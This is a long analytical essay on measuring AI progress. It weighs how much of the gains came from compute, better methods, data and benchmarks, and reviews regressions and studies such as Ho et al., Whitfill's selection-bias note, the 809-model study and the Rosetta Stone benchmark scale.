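Clinical research differs from image recognition in much more than whether researchers share data. One more data point may require doctors to treat a patient and wait months or years for the outcome, while a labelled photograph costs very little. Clinical researchers also have to protect patients' privacy and safety. Even if hospitals pooled all their records, medicine would probably still progress more slowly than image recognition. Expensive data can slow a field down and make people less willing to share, so slow progress and limited sharing often occur together.

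Differences between tasks make it hard to compare fields that have challenges with fields that don't. In exploratory data analysis, researchers look through a dataset for interesting patterns without deciding beforehand what would count as success, so there is no score for judging whether the field is slow. Tasks that are easy to score may also be easier to solve. If people mostly create challenges for such tasks, fields with challenges will advance faster even if the challenges add nothing.

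The Netflix and biometric contests make a fairer comparison because they had clear tasks and shared data, and lacked only shared code. But they are odd examples of slow progress. The Netflix contest spread a successful method, and Donoho himself credits contests with producing human-level recognition of faces and fingerprints. Some of that success may have come from more open contests, since he says that only some of DARPA's challenges let entrants keep their methods secret. Even so, these examples suggest that a public score can bring rapid progress when much of the code stays private.

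Donoho doesn't measure the speed of progress in any of these fields. Fields that adopted challenges recently would provide better evidence, since the cost of their data and the difficulty of their tasks probably changed little at the time. He mentions, for example, a contest for reconstructing signals in nuclear magnetic resonance, a technique for studying molecules, and Benchopt, which compares optimisation programs by speed and accuracy. A study could test whether improvement sped up by comparing these fields before and after they adopted challenges, and by comparing them with similar fields that have no contest.

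### Closed laboratories since 2022

The leading AI companies provide a test in the opposite direction. They developed in a field where research was open, but by 2023 most of them had stopped sharing much of their own, with Meta the main exception. Donoho expected their advantage to be temporary and quoted a leaked memo in which an employee of one company wrote that "we have no moat". Three years later, the closed companies still hold the top scores on new tests of reasoning.

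Open sharing may never have been as important as Donoho thought, because a company with enough computing power, data and skilled staff can improve its models without help from a worldwide community. Training compute kept growing rapidly, so progress could have continued even if secrecy made research on methods less productive.

The other reading is that the companies stopped sharing with outsiders but kept sharing internally. A single company with hundreds or thousands of researchers who can rerun each other's experiments may be large enough to get most of the benefit of sharing. The companies can also still read what open laboratories publish. On this reading, progress would have been even faster if they had remained open, because rivals would not have had to discover the same things separately.

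Both readings are consistent with continued progress. The second is compatible with the idea that easy sharing speeds up research, but not with Donoho's stronger expectation that an open community would soon catch up with a few rich companies. A sharp fall in algorithmic progress after 2022, measured separately from the growth in compute, would suggest that secrecy slowed research. The estimate would have to account for the increase in the number of researchers, which might have masked such a fall.

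Computer chess moved the other way, from mostly commercial programs to strong free ones whose code anyone could read. On the rating list that Silver cites, the best software gained about 500 Elo points on comparable hardware in the decade to 2014. Both programs he compares, Shredder and Komodo, were commercial. Robert Houdart, who wrote the top-rated program of 2013, told interviewers that open programs had helped him a great deal. Yet Grace found no general burst of progress in the ratings that she could attribute to open code. The benefits of sharing are hard to isolate here too, because commercial programmers could borrow ideas from the open programs.

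Public testing continued in both computer chess and the AI companies whether the code was open or closed, so neither history isolates the effect of benchmarks. Isolating it would require a period in which researchers kept their code and computing power but lost their common measure of success.

### ARC-AGI-3, before and after

*ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, seems to offer a clean before-and-after comparison. Players must solve its interactive puzzles by trial and error, without being told the rules. People could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November 2026, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

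The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from almost nothing to 70% in eight months is a large, real gain in models' ability to solve these puzzles. But we can't infer from it how GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored if nobody had published the benchmark. The designers chose puzzles that the models of the time could not solve, so almost any general improvement would have raised the score. Over those months, companies also built new models with more computing power and better training methods.

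The benchmark may well have contributed. It gave developers a public weakness to fix, and they could have created similar puzzles for training or changed how their models explored an unfamiliar environment. Since the companies publish little about their training, outsiders can't tell how much of this they did. The same model's score also differed by almost 30 points between the two setups, so the score depends partly on the setup and not only on the model.

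To estimate the benchmark's effect, the designers would have needed a second set of puzzles, equally hard but of a noticeably different kind, that they kept secret until November. If new models had improved just as much on the secret set, general progress would be the likelier explanation. A much smaller improvement would suggest that developers had worked specifically on the published kind of puzzle. But skills learned for the published puzzles might also help with the secret ones, so even an equal improvement on both sets could be partly due to the benchmark.

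## Statistical decompositions of progress from 2012 to 2023

Computer chess is unusual because anyone can rerun old programs on new machines. For most of machine learning, researchers have to work from published records, which give each model's score and date and sometimes enough detail to estimate its training compute. Several groups have fitted equations to these records to divide progress among compute, data and methods. The best-known estimate implies that growing compute supplied about 62% of the gain in language models from 2014 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, and better methods the other 38%. This split is much less certain than it looks, and neither share measures what benchmarks contributed.

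### How the method works

Researchers collect the scores of many models on the same benchmark, along with each model's compute, data and publication date. They then fit an equation in which the score depends on compute and date. The compute term describes how much scores improve with more compute at a given date. The date term describes how much scores improve each year at a given level of compute, which they call algorithmic progress.

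To compare better methods with added compute, a researcher can convert the yearly gain from methods into the increase in compute that would produce the same gain. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, and in one year the score rises by 12 points while compute grows fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth is about 0.7 of a tenfold increase, so it accounts for about 7 points. The other 5 points are equivalent to half of a tenfold increase, or about 3.2 times the compute. The researcher would report that methods became about 3.2 times as efficient that year.

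This answer is very sensitive to the estimated effect of compute. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, half the original estimate, then compute explains 3.5 of the 12 points. Gaining the other 8.5 points through compute alone would take 50 times as much of it, so the estimated improvement in methods rises from 3.2-fold to 50-fold.

Economists explain economic growth in a similar way. They measure how much machinery and labour have grown, weight each by its effect on output, and attribute the remaining growth to productivity. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes algorithmic progress in the same form:

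growth of methods = (growth of performance ÷ e) − growth of compute

Here e is the percentage by which performance rises when compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. The residual is the progress left after subtracting the contribution of compute. It includes the effects of new network designs, as well as cleaner data, more careful tuning, more lenient scoring and errors in the compute figures. Economists usually take the equivalent weights from separate records of wages and profits, but most studies of AI estimate e from the same models as the residual, so a mistake about compute also distorts the estimate for methods.

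### Two studies of ImageNet

For *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues searched 1,527 papers covering nine kinds of task, from image classification to translation. Few gave enough detail to work out the compute. For ImageNet, which had the most data, they found 208 models but could count the training operations of only 80.

Among those 80 models, compute alone explains 71% of the variation in error rates, a figure that Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson later quoted. On the fitted line, halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much compute. But the line has no term for date, so its estimate of compute's effect includes the effect of any improvements in methods that came at the same time as increases in compute.

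When Thompson and colleagues added the year to the equation, it explained 82% of the variation, and the estimated effect of compute fell by about a fifth. By this estimate, three years of better methods reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. With methods held fixed, halving the error would take more than 40,000 times as much compute, up from the earlier estimate of 5,000. The 71% therefore does not measure compute's share of progress, just as the 88% for chess did not.

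Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended the ImageNet data to estimate the shares directly. They kept at most three models per paper. They also left out later re-implementations of old models, because these might benefit from newer software. Their equation combines a score for data with a score for effective compute, which is compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods that use it:

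effective compute score = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One more year adds 0.159 to this score. Getting the same increase from compute alone would mean raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which multiplies compute by about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the estimate on many random resamples of their data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months. Over ten years, the compute needed would fall 28-fold if it halved every 25 months and a billionfold if it halved every 4 months.

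*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, attributes roughly 45% of the improvement to compute, 45% to methods and 10% to data. These estimates are fragile because, with so few models, very different parameter values for the equation fitted almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about plausible values to keep the estimates for data realistic.

They preferred this approach to measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy, because that result depends heavily on the accuracy chosen. In their data, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves in less than one month. Old methods might need enormous compute to reach 88%, or never reach it, so a demanding threshold makes new methods look almost infinitely better. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found a 44-fold saving in compute when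 they retrained image classifiers to match AlexNet's accuracy, an easy threshold by later standards.

### Language models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to text. The researchers gathered more than 400 models published between 2012 and 2023 and had enough information to use 231. The models were tested on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both made from Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Erdil and Thompson also worked on this study, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated groups.

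They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and allowed both parameters and data to become more effective every year:

L = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

In this equation, e is the base of natural logarithms, t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates at which methods make parameters and data more effective. A model with N parameters in year t is assumed to do as well as a model from the reference year with N × e^(gt) parameters. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, better methods raise effective compute at the rate g + h. Most versions of the equation omit the scaling law's floor on the loss, which could not be estimated precisely from the data.

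Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Across the main versions, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. They describe this as a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the main text. In the first version of the paper, posted in March 2024, they gave a narrower range of about 5 to 14 months.

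Both the ImageNet and language studies used Shapley decompositions to divide the improvement between particular models:

| Models compared | More compute (images) or parameters (text) | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 35% | none | 65% |
| Images: AlexNet to ViT-e | 44% | 15% | 42% |
| Images: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Text: recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 17% | 40% | 44% |
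| Text: recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Text: transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% |

An LSTM is an improved recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time. For text, larger models and more data both take more compute, so those two columns together give the contribution of scaling.

Methods account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons. Ho and colleagues found no sign that methods had started improving more slowly, so they think the share fell mainly because compute began to grow faster. But their test could easily have missed a change, and the data end in 2023, too early to show whether secrecy at the leading companies later slowed research.

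The last column also measures something narrower than its heading suggests, because the equations assume that all models published at the same time have equally good methods. The 44% for the LSTM therefore reflects the average improvement over four years. A useless design published on the same day, with the same number of parameters and the same data, would have had the same predicted loss and the same 44%.

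Ho and colleagues gave only the transformer a separate term. They estimate its compute-equivalent gain at 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), meaning that compute would have to grow by a factor of 9.6 to match the transformer's benefit. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 23% of the total gain from methods. The true figure could be higher, because transformers handle long passages well and many of the tests may have used short ones.

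Better data could account for much of the rest. A model can learn more from the same amount of text because the training method is better or because the text is cleaner, and the equation cannot separate the two effects. In the final version of the paper, almost all of the improvement credited to methods comes from more effective data rather than more effective parameters. Anson Ho has since called this weak evidence, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

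### Working out the shares

The paper's most quoted result is that better methods improved performance from 2014 to 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The models go back to 2012, but the figure starts in 2014 because that is the date of the earliest model with known training compute. Nine years is 108 months, or 14.4 halvings at 7.5 months each, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* dates the figure to 2012–2023, but eleven years at the same rate would give about 200,000.

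A chart in the paper shows compute growing 17-million-fold over the same nine years. That is about 7.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), compared with 4.3 for methods. Compute supplied 7.2 of the 11.5 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, or roughly 62%. The Shapley decompositions divide a different quantity, the fall in loss.

The result changes with the inputs:

| Assumption | Growth in compute | Gain from methods | Compute's share |
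|---|---|---|---|
| Chart's figure for compute | 17 million | 22,000 | 62% |
| Main text's figure for compute | 1 million | 22,000 | 58% |
| Compute needs halve every 22.5 months | 17 million | 28 | 83% |
| Compute needs halve every 1.7 months | 17 million | about 10^19 | 27% |

The last row is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues are also sceptical of such fast rates. But even without that row, the data are consistent with compute's share being well above four-fifths or below half.

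Ho and colleagues also describe the 22,000-fold figure as a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data shows a 10,000-fold saving, since observing one would require someone to have trained an enormous model with 2014 methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that experiments rerunning old methods at small scales account for less than a 100-fold saving.

### Why compute and time are hard to separate

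If every model had used exactly five times as much compute as the models of the year before, a model's date would determine its compute, and no equation could separate their effects. An analyst could credit the whole improvement to either compute or methods, and both explanations would fit the data equally well.

These estimates are possible because models from the same year vary in size, so the estimated effect of compute depends largely on comparisons between large and small models of the same period. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scaling and better methods often arrived together and are hard to separate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by estimating the effect of compute only among models that share a training recipe, so that methods stay roughly the same.

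Comparing large and small models would still mislead if the published models weren't typical. A small model may need a clever method to get published, while a very large one can get published by setting a record. The small models in the sample would then have better methods than most small models, which would make extra compute seem less useful than it is. As the earlier example showed, this would make progress in methods look faster than it was.

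Thompson and colleagues checked whether the most efficient tenth of the ImageNet models followed a different pattern and found a similar effect of compute. This suggests that mediocre papers did not distort their result much. The check cannot correct for models that nobody published, or for the many published models with no usable compute figures.

### Whitfill's objection

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies a related problem with how developers choose their inputs. In Ho and colleagues' equation, every developer in a given year has methods of the same quality. In reality, some developers have better methods than others, and they can learn how good their methods are from small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use in a large one.

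If developers with better methods also use more data, an analyst will attribute some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. If they use less data, the analyst will overestimate it. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company whose methods already put it ahead has less reason to pay for more data.

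The error could be large in either direction. Whitfill simulated records in which methods really improved by 45% a year, using the dates and dataset sizes from the language study. The estimated improvement was only 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact size of these errors depends on Whitfill's assumption about how much developers differ, and nobody knows the true amount.

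Experiments that keep methods fixed suggest that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. The scaling law's data exponent, b, is about 0.37 in these experiments, but Ho and colleagues estimate it at about 0.04. The rate is the date coefficient divided by this exponent, so if the exponent is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high.

The correction divides the logarithmic yearly growth rate by nine, so it would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to its ninth root, about 3-fold. Compute's share would rise from 62% to about 94%.

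That correction is probably too large, because the two exponents do not measure quite the same thing. The experiments' formula includes a floor on the loss, and most of Ho and colleagues' equations do not. The model from earlier, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, has a loss of 2.53, which includes a data penalty of about 0.36. Adding 1% more tokens reduces the penalty by 0.37% but the whole loss by only about 0.05%. An equation without a floor would therefore need an exponent far below 0.37 even if the sample were unbiased. The date coefficient would shrink too, so its ratio to the exponent could still be about right. Ho and colleagues report that including the floor made no practical difference to their halving times.

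Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and says that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. Even if the factor is wrong, the general objection still applies to almost any estimate that relies on the assumption that developers' choices of compute are unrelated to the quality of their methods.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, because different kinds of estimate, including figures from AI companies, point to rapid progress. Their agreement is some support, but he also says that the main approaches have similar weaknesses, so they may all be biased in the same way. Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code, which changed the numbers very little. With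 updated data, the central estimate is a threefold improvement each year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

Ho and Whitfill now largely agree about what to do next. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they argue that statistical work on existing records has already yielded much of its value and that experiments would add more. Whitfill's note also suggests looking for outside events that changed how much compute developers had but not how good their methods were. A late delivery of chips to some laboratories might be one, if the delay was unrelated to the quality of their research.

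### Adding researchers to the equation

None of these equations includes the people who invent the methods. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, add them with a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, K is the stock of computing capacity in the United States, and L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts employed there. A is productivity, the residual. According to the formula, 1% more computing capacity raises output by 0.2%, and 1% more workers raises it by 0.8%.

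Douglas and Verstyuk based these exponents on US industry accounts for 2017 rather than estimating them from AI results. In those accounts, research and development firms paid their employees about 80% of the value they added. In a competitive market, that share should equal the exponent on labour. Economists have known since 1944 that estimating exponents from results introduces bias, because managers adjust their inputs when productivity changes. Whitfill makes essentially the same objection about AI.

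The formula helps explain why research output grows so much more slowly than computing power. AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, and computing capacity about every two. Five doublings of capacity in a decade multiply output by 2^(5 × 0.2), or 2. If the number of researchers also doubled once in that decade, output would grow by another factor of 2^0.8, or 1.7. Compute would then account for 56% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, even though a 1% increase in researchers raises output four times as much as a 1% increase in compute. Douglas and Verstyuk can therefore call Moore's law the main driver of progress and still argue that people underrate the contribution of researchers.

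However, the importance of researchers here is mostly assumed, because it follows from the exponents. Ho and Whitfill apply the same reasoning about competitive markets to OpenAI's spending and estimate an exponent on compute of about 0.67. Ten times the compute would raise output 1.6-fold with an exponent of 0.2 and 4.7-fold with 0.67. A typical research firm in 2017 may be a poor guide to a company that spends most of its research money on chips.

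The measures of the inputs are also rough. Many systems analysts have never worked on AI, but counting only researchers who work on language models wouldn't solve the problem because, as Ho and Whitfill note, language models also use ideas from computer vision, such as residual connections. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of all computing stayed constant, but they doubt this because revenue at the chip maker Nvidia rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

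Benchmark performance has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, faster than the formula predicts. The main measure, an index of 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, rises both when models score better and when researchers introduce new benchmarks. The study therefore counts benchmark creation as part of the output, and its formula cannot be used to determine whether new benchmarks also helped models score better.

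### Where the effect of benchmarks goes

The ImageNet and language studies also use benchmarks to measure the outcome, so their samples can't be used to compare progress with and without benchmarks. Any effect that benchmarks had is counted in the other terms. If they helped researchers choose better methods, the benefit is in the date term, and if they attracted money for larger training runs, it is in the compute term.

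The equation fitted to the 231 language models cannot show how much of the methods' 38% share of progress is due to benchmarks. If methods would have improved half as fast without benchmarks, they would have become about 150 times as efficient over the nine years instead of 22,000 times. On a logarithmic scale, benchmarks would then account for half of the 38%, or 19% of the total gain. If benchmarks made no difference to methods, they would account for none of the 38%. The models' scores, dates, sizes and datasets would be the same in both cases, so the fitted equation would be too. Benchmarks' share of the total gain could also exceed 38%, because they may be responsible for some of the growth in compute.

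More data of the same kind wouldn't help show how much benchmarks contributed. A new test could not have influenced the old models, but running it on all of them today would probably show a similar trend. Ho and colleagues did something close to this when they evaluated 25 of the models themselves. They also tried equations that allow a different rate of progress on each benchmark, but these compare benchmarks with each other, not with progress in the absence of benchmarks.

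The date term can also include gains that appear only on benchmarks. Anson Ho notes that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at real work, and he thinks this makes estimates of progress somewhat too high. Benchmarks may therefore have raised the estimated trend both by helping researchers find better methods and by encouraging them to train for the test, and the regression cannot separate these two effects.

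## Statistical decompositions of recent language models

Since 2023, researchers have had many more models to compare, but their estimates still differ. In one regression, growing compute accounts for the entire rise in the best scores between 2023 and early 2025. Figures from another study imply that compute and better methods contributed about equally. In both studies, some of what is counted as better methods may come from training models on the kinds of questions used in benchmarks.

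### One regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. For each model they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and they calculated its training compute as 6ND. They then fitted this equation:

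log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds of a correct answer are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 88% has log-odds of 2. This scale suits test scores because they can't go above 100%, so points are harder to gain near the top. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds wherever a model starts, which raises a score of 50% to 69% and a score of 90% to 95%.

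The period effect measures improvement shared by all developers across three periods of nine months to a year. The developer effect measures a company's lasting advantage, with separate terms for ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The remainder is specific to each model.

Including a separate term for each company partly answers Whitfill's objection to the earlier language study. But efficiency still varies widely among models from the same company. After adjusting for compute, period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

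### A third of the differences, or nearly all of them

In a Shapley decomposition, which averages each cause's contribution over the orders in which causes could be added, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models and 45% among the 122 models from major developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects account for 14–34% and shared progress for 3–10%.

In the full sample, 47% of the variation remains unexplained, partly because of how the dataset was built. About 770 of the leaderboard's entries are versions of 211 base models, which people adapted in different ways. Each version usually has the same compute figure as its base model, so compute cannot explain why some versions of a base model score higher than others.

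At the frontier, compute matters much more. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after an adjustment for lucky guesses. The best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. In log-odds, the score rose by about 2.5, from −0.84 to 1.70. By the paper's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, or 3.7 factors of ten. At 0.79 log-odds per factor of ten, that corresponds to a gain of 2.9. Shared progress added another 0.7, equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute.

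| Source of the change | All 809 models | Larger models from major developers |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| OpenAI's efficiency compared with Meta's | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Differences particular to the two models | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The middle column shows the paper's main result, that compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Compute's share is low across all models but high at the frontier because two models picked at random often have similar compute and differ for other reasons, while the best models of 2023 and 2025 differed enormously in compute.

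Mertens and colleagues summarise the frontier result as 80–90%, which is compute's share of a top model's performance (77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5) rather than its share of the improvement between those two models. The share depends on the starting point from which performance is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the starting point is a model trained with about 10^18 FLOP, less than Google used for the original transformer. Starting from 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81%.

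### How firm the frontier result is

The −1.3 in the table is a warning sign because it means GPT-4.5 did much worse than the equation predicts from its compute, date and developer, while Llama 2 70B did better. One possible reason is that extra compute helps less at the top of the range. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. The right-hand column uses the coefficients from that group. With these, compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5, or about two-thirds, and the shared gain in efficiency rises from 7.5-fold to about 50-fold.

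GPT-4.5 may also have used less compute than the paper assumes. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues relied on an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they acknowledge that the estimate is very uncertain. Their figure, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is 190 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than two years earlier. If compute had grown fivefold a year, the average rate Epoch AI reports for frontier models, the increase would have been about 23-fold. Compute would then have contributed about 2.2 with the main slope and 1.3 with the lower one.

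The paper repeats the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates for closed models, which makes DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute is again the largest contributor, at 1.5. But the table gives a total improvement of 2.5, while the listed contributions add up to 1.2 and the two models' scores imply 1.8.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is also too high. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The paper's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is what 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using 37 billion parameters instead gives about 18 times less compute, or roughly four times as much as Llama 2 70B. Compute's contribution then falls from 1.5 to about 0.5, though correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the dataset would also change the slope.

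Compute was probably the largest single cause of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, since it increased 600-fold even on a much lower estimate. But DeepSeek-V3 reached 73% with only a few times Llama 2's compute, so a large part of the improvement did not require such a large increase in compute.

### Smaller models and borrowed compute

Better methods matter more when the goal is to match an old score with less compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction was about 8,000-fold.

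Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. The 50-fold saving doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI gives an older example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. Distillation is an improvement for anyone who already has the larger model, but it can't replace the training run that produced it.

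The same problem affects the comparison of companies. Microsoft appears to use compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Microsoft's Phi models were trained largely on synthetic text written by other models, and the regression does not count the compute behind those models. DeepSeek's figure may be low partly because its compute was overcounted.

On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the shared gain in efficiency is 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold, and the gap between a company's more and less efficient models is 186-fold rather than 41-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have worked on mathematics in particular. If so, part of the estimated efficiency reflects developers' choices about which tasks to train for.

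### Practising for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured how much such decisions matter. The paper defines training on the test task as using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks when training a model, which can happen without the model seeing any of the test questions. For example, developers might add other multiple-choice questions to the training text, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores. The makers of Llama 3 chose their data partly in this way.

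The researchers compared 56 base models (models not yet tuned for conversation) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. At the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An analyst would normally count that advantage as algorithmic progress.

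They then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the difference between the two groups became small and statistically insignificant. Before this training, the newer models had greatly raised the best scores available at each level of compute, but the training reduced that improvement to a sixth of its original size.

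Other experiments support the same explanation. When the researchers gave the practice only to older models, those models gained an advantage over unpractised ones similar to that of the newer models. The researchers also tested different question formats. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage under the usual scoring, which checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. A large advantage appeared when the researchers listed the answers as options, as MMLU does. When they removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared. So the newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and had not memorised the test or learned many more facts.

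Preparation for a benchmark can be mistaken for better methods. If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score, and practice with the format adds 7, a standard decomposition will show a fivefold gain in the efficiency of methods, even though the practice added nothing to the model's knowledge.

The newer models may still have had other advantages after the adjustment. With only 56 models, a modest difference could go undetected, and intensive practice might hide some real differences in what the models had learned earlier. The gain on GSM8K also reflects more than familiarity with the format, since a model learns some mathematics from 600,000 worked problems. But the older models learned the same thing with very little extra compute, so better network design is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

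MMLU and GSM8K influenced what developers put into their training data, which raised scores on these benchmarks. The benchmarks contributed to real progress if the new skills are useful elsewhere, but mostly raised scores if the skills help only with questions in the same format.

The timing also casts doubt on the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found. Their period effect is 0.70 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 for July 2024 to March 2025, both compared with the year before October 2023. All of the measured 7.5-fold gain therefore appeared around the time training on the test task became common. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same problem on it and four other benchmarks, and among 36 models tuned for instructions or conversation. Such training may account for much of the 7.5-fold gain, although nobody has applied the adjustment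 to all 809 models.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Relying on a single benchmark makes such problems worse, and it also limits how long a trend anyone can measure, since models soon score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model needs a score on every benchmark, as long as there is enough overlap to connect them. The study assumes that

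score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ, the inverse of the log-odds function, turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 4, a model whose capability exceeds the difficulty by 0.5 units should score 88%.

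The researchers chose the values that best fit all the scores together, and set the arbitrary zero point at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The study estimates the effect of compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own training recipe. On average, capability rises by 0.168 units when the natural logarithm of compute increases by 1. At fixed compute, frontier capability rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

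Compute plays a much smaller role in these figures than in the regression on 809 models. Fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units a year. Methods add 0.30, so each contributes about half of the total, which is close to the observed 0.55. One reason for the difference between the two estimates is that the Rosetta Stone data include reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, while Mertens and colleagues excluded them.

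The central estimate rests on only twelve Llama models, and results differ between the three families. Llama 2 gives a fourfold yearly saving in compute and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold saving. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no saving to 50-fold. In units of capability, methods added somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 a year, or from less than a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

Other ways of analysing the same data don't narrow the range much:

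| Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|
| Llama families, average | 6-fold |
| Including distilled models | 5-fold |
| Effect of compute estimated from all models, frontier of capability | 2.7-fold |
| Ordinary regression on compute and date | 20-fold |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 2-fold to 400-fold, median about 10-fold |

Direct comparisons of models released close together can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that difference to a year would give a 5^12-fold improvement in compute efficiency, or more than 200 million times.

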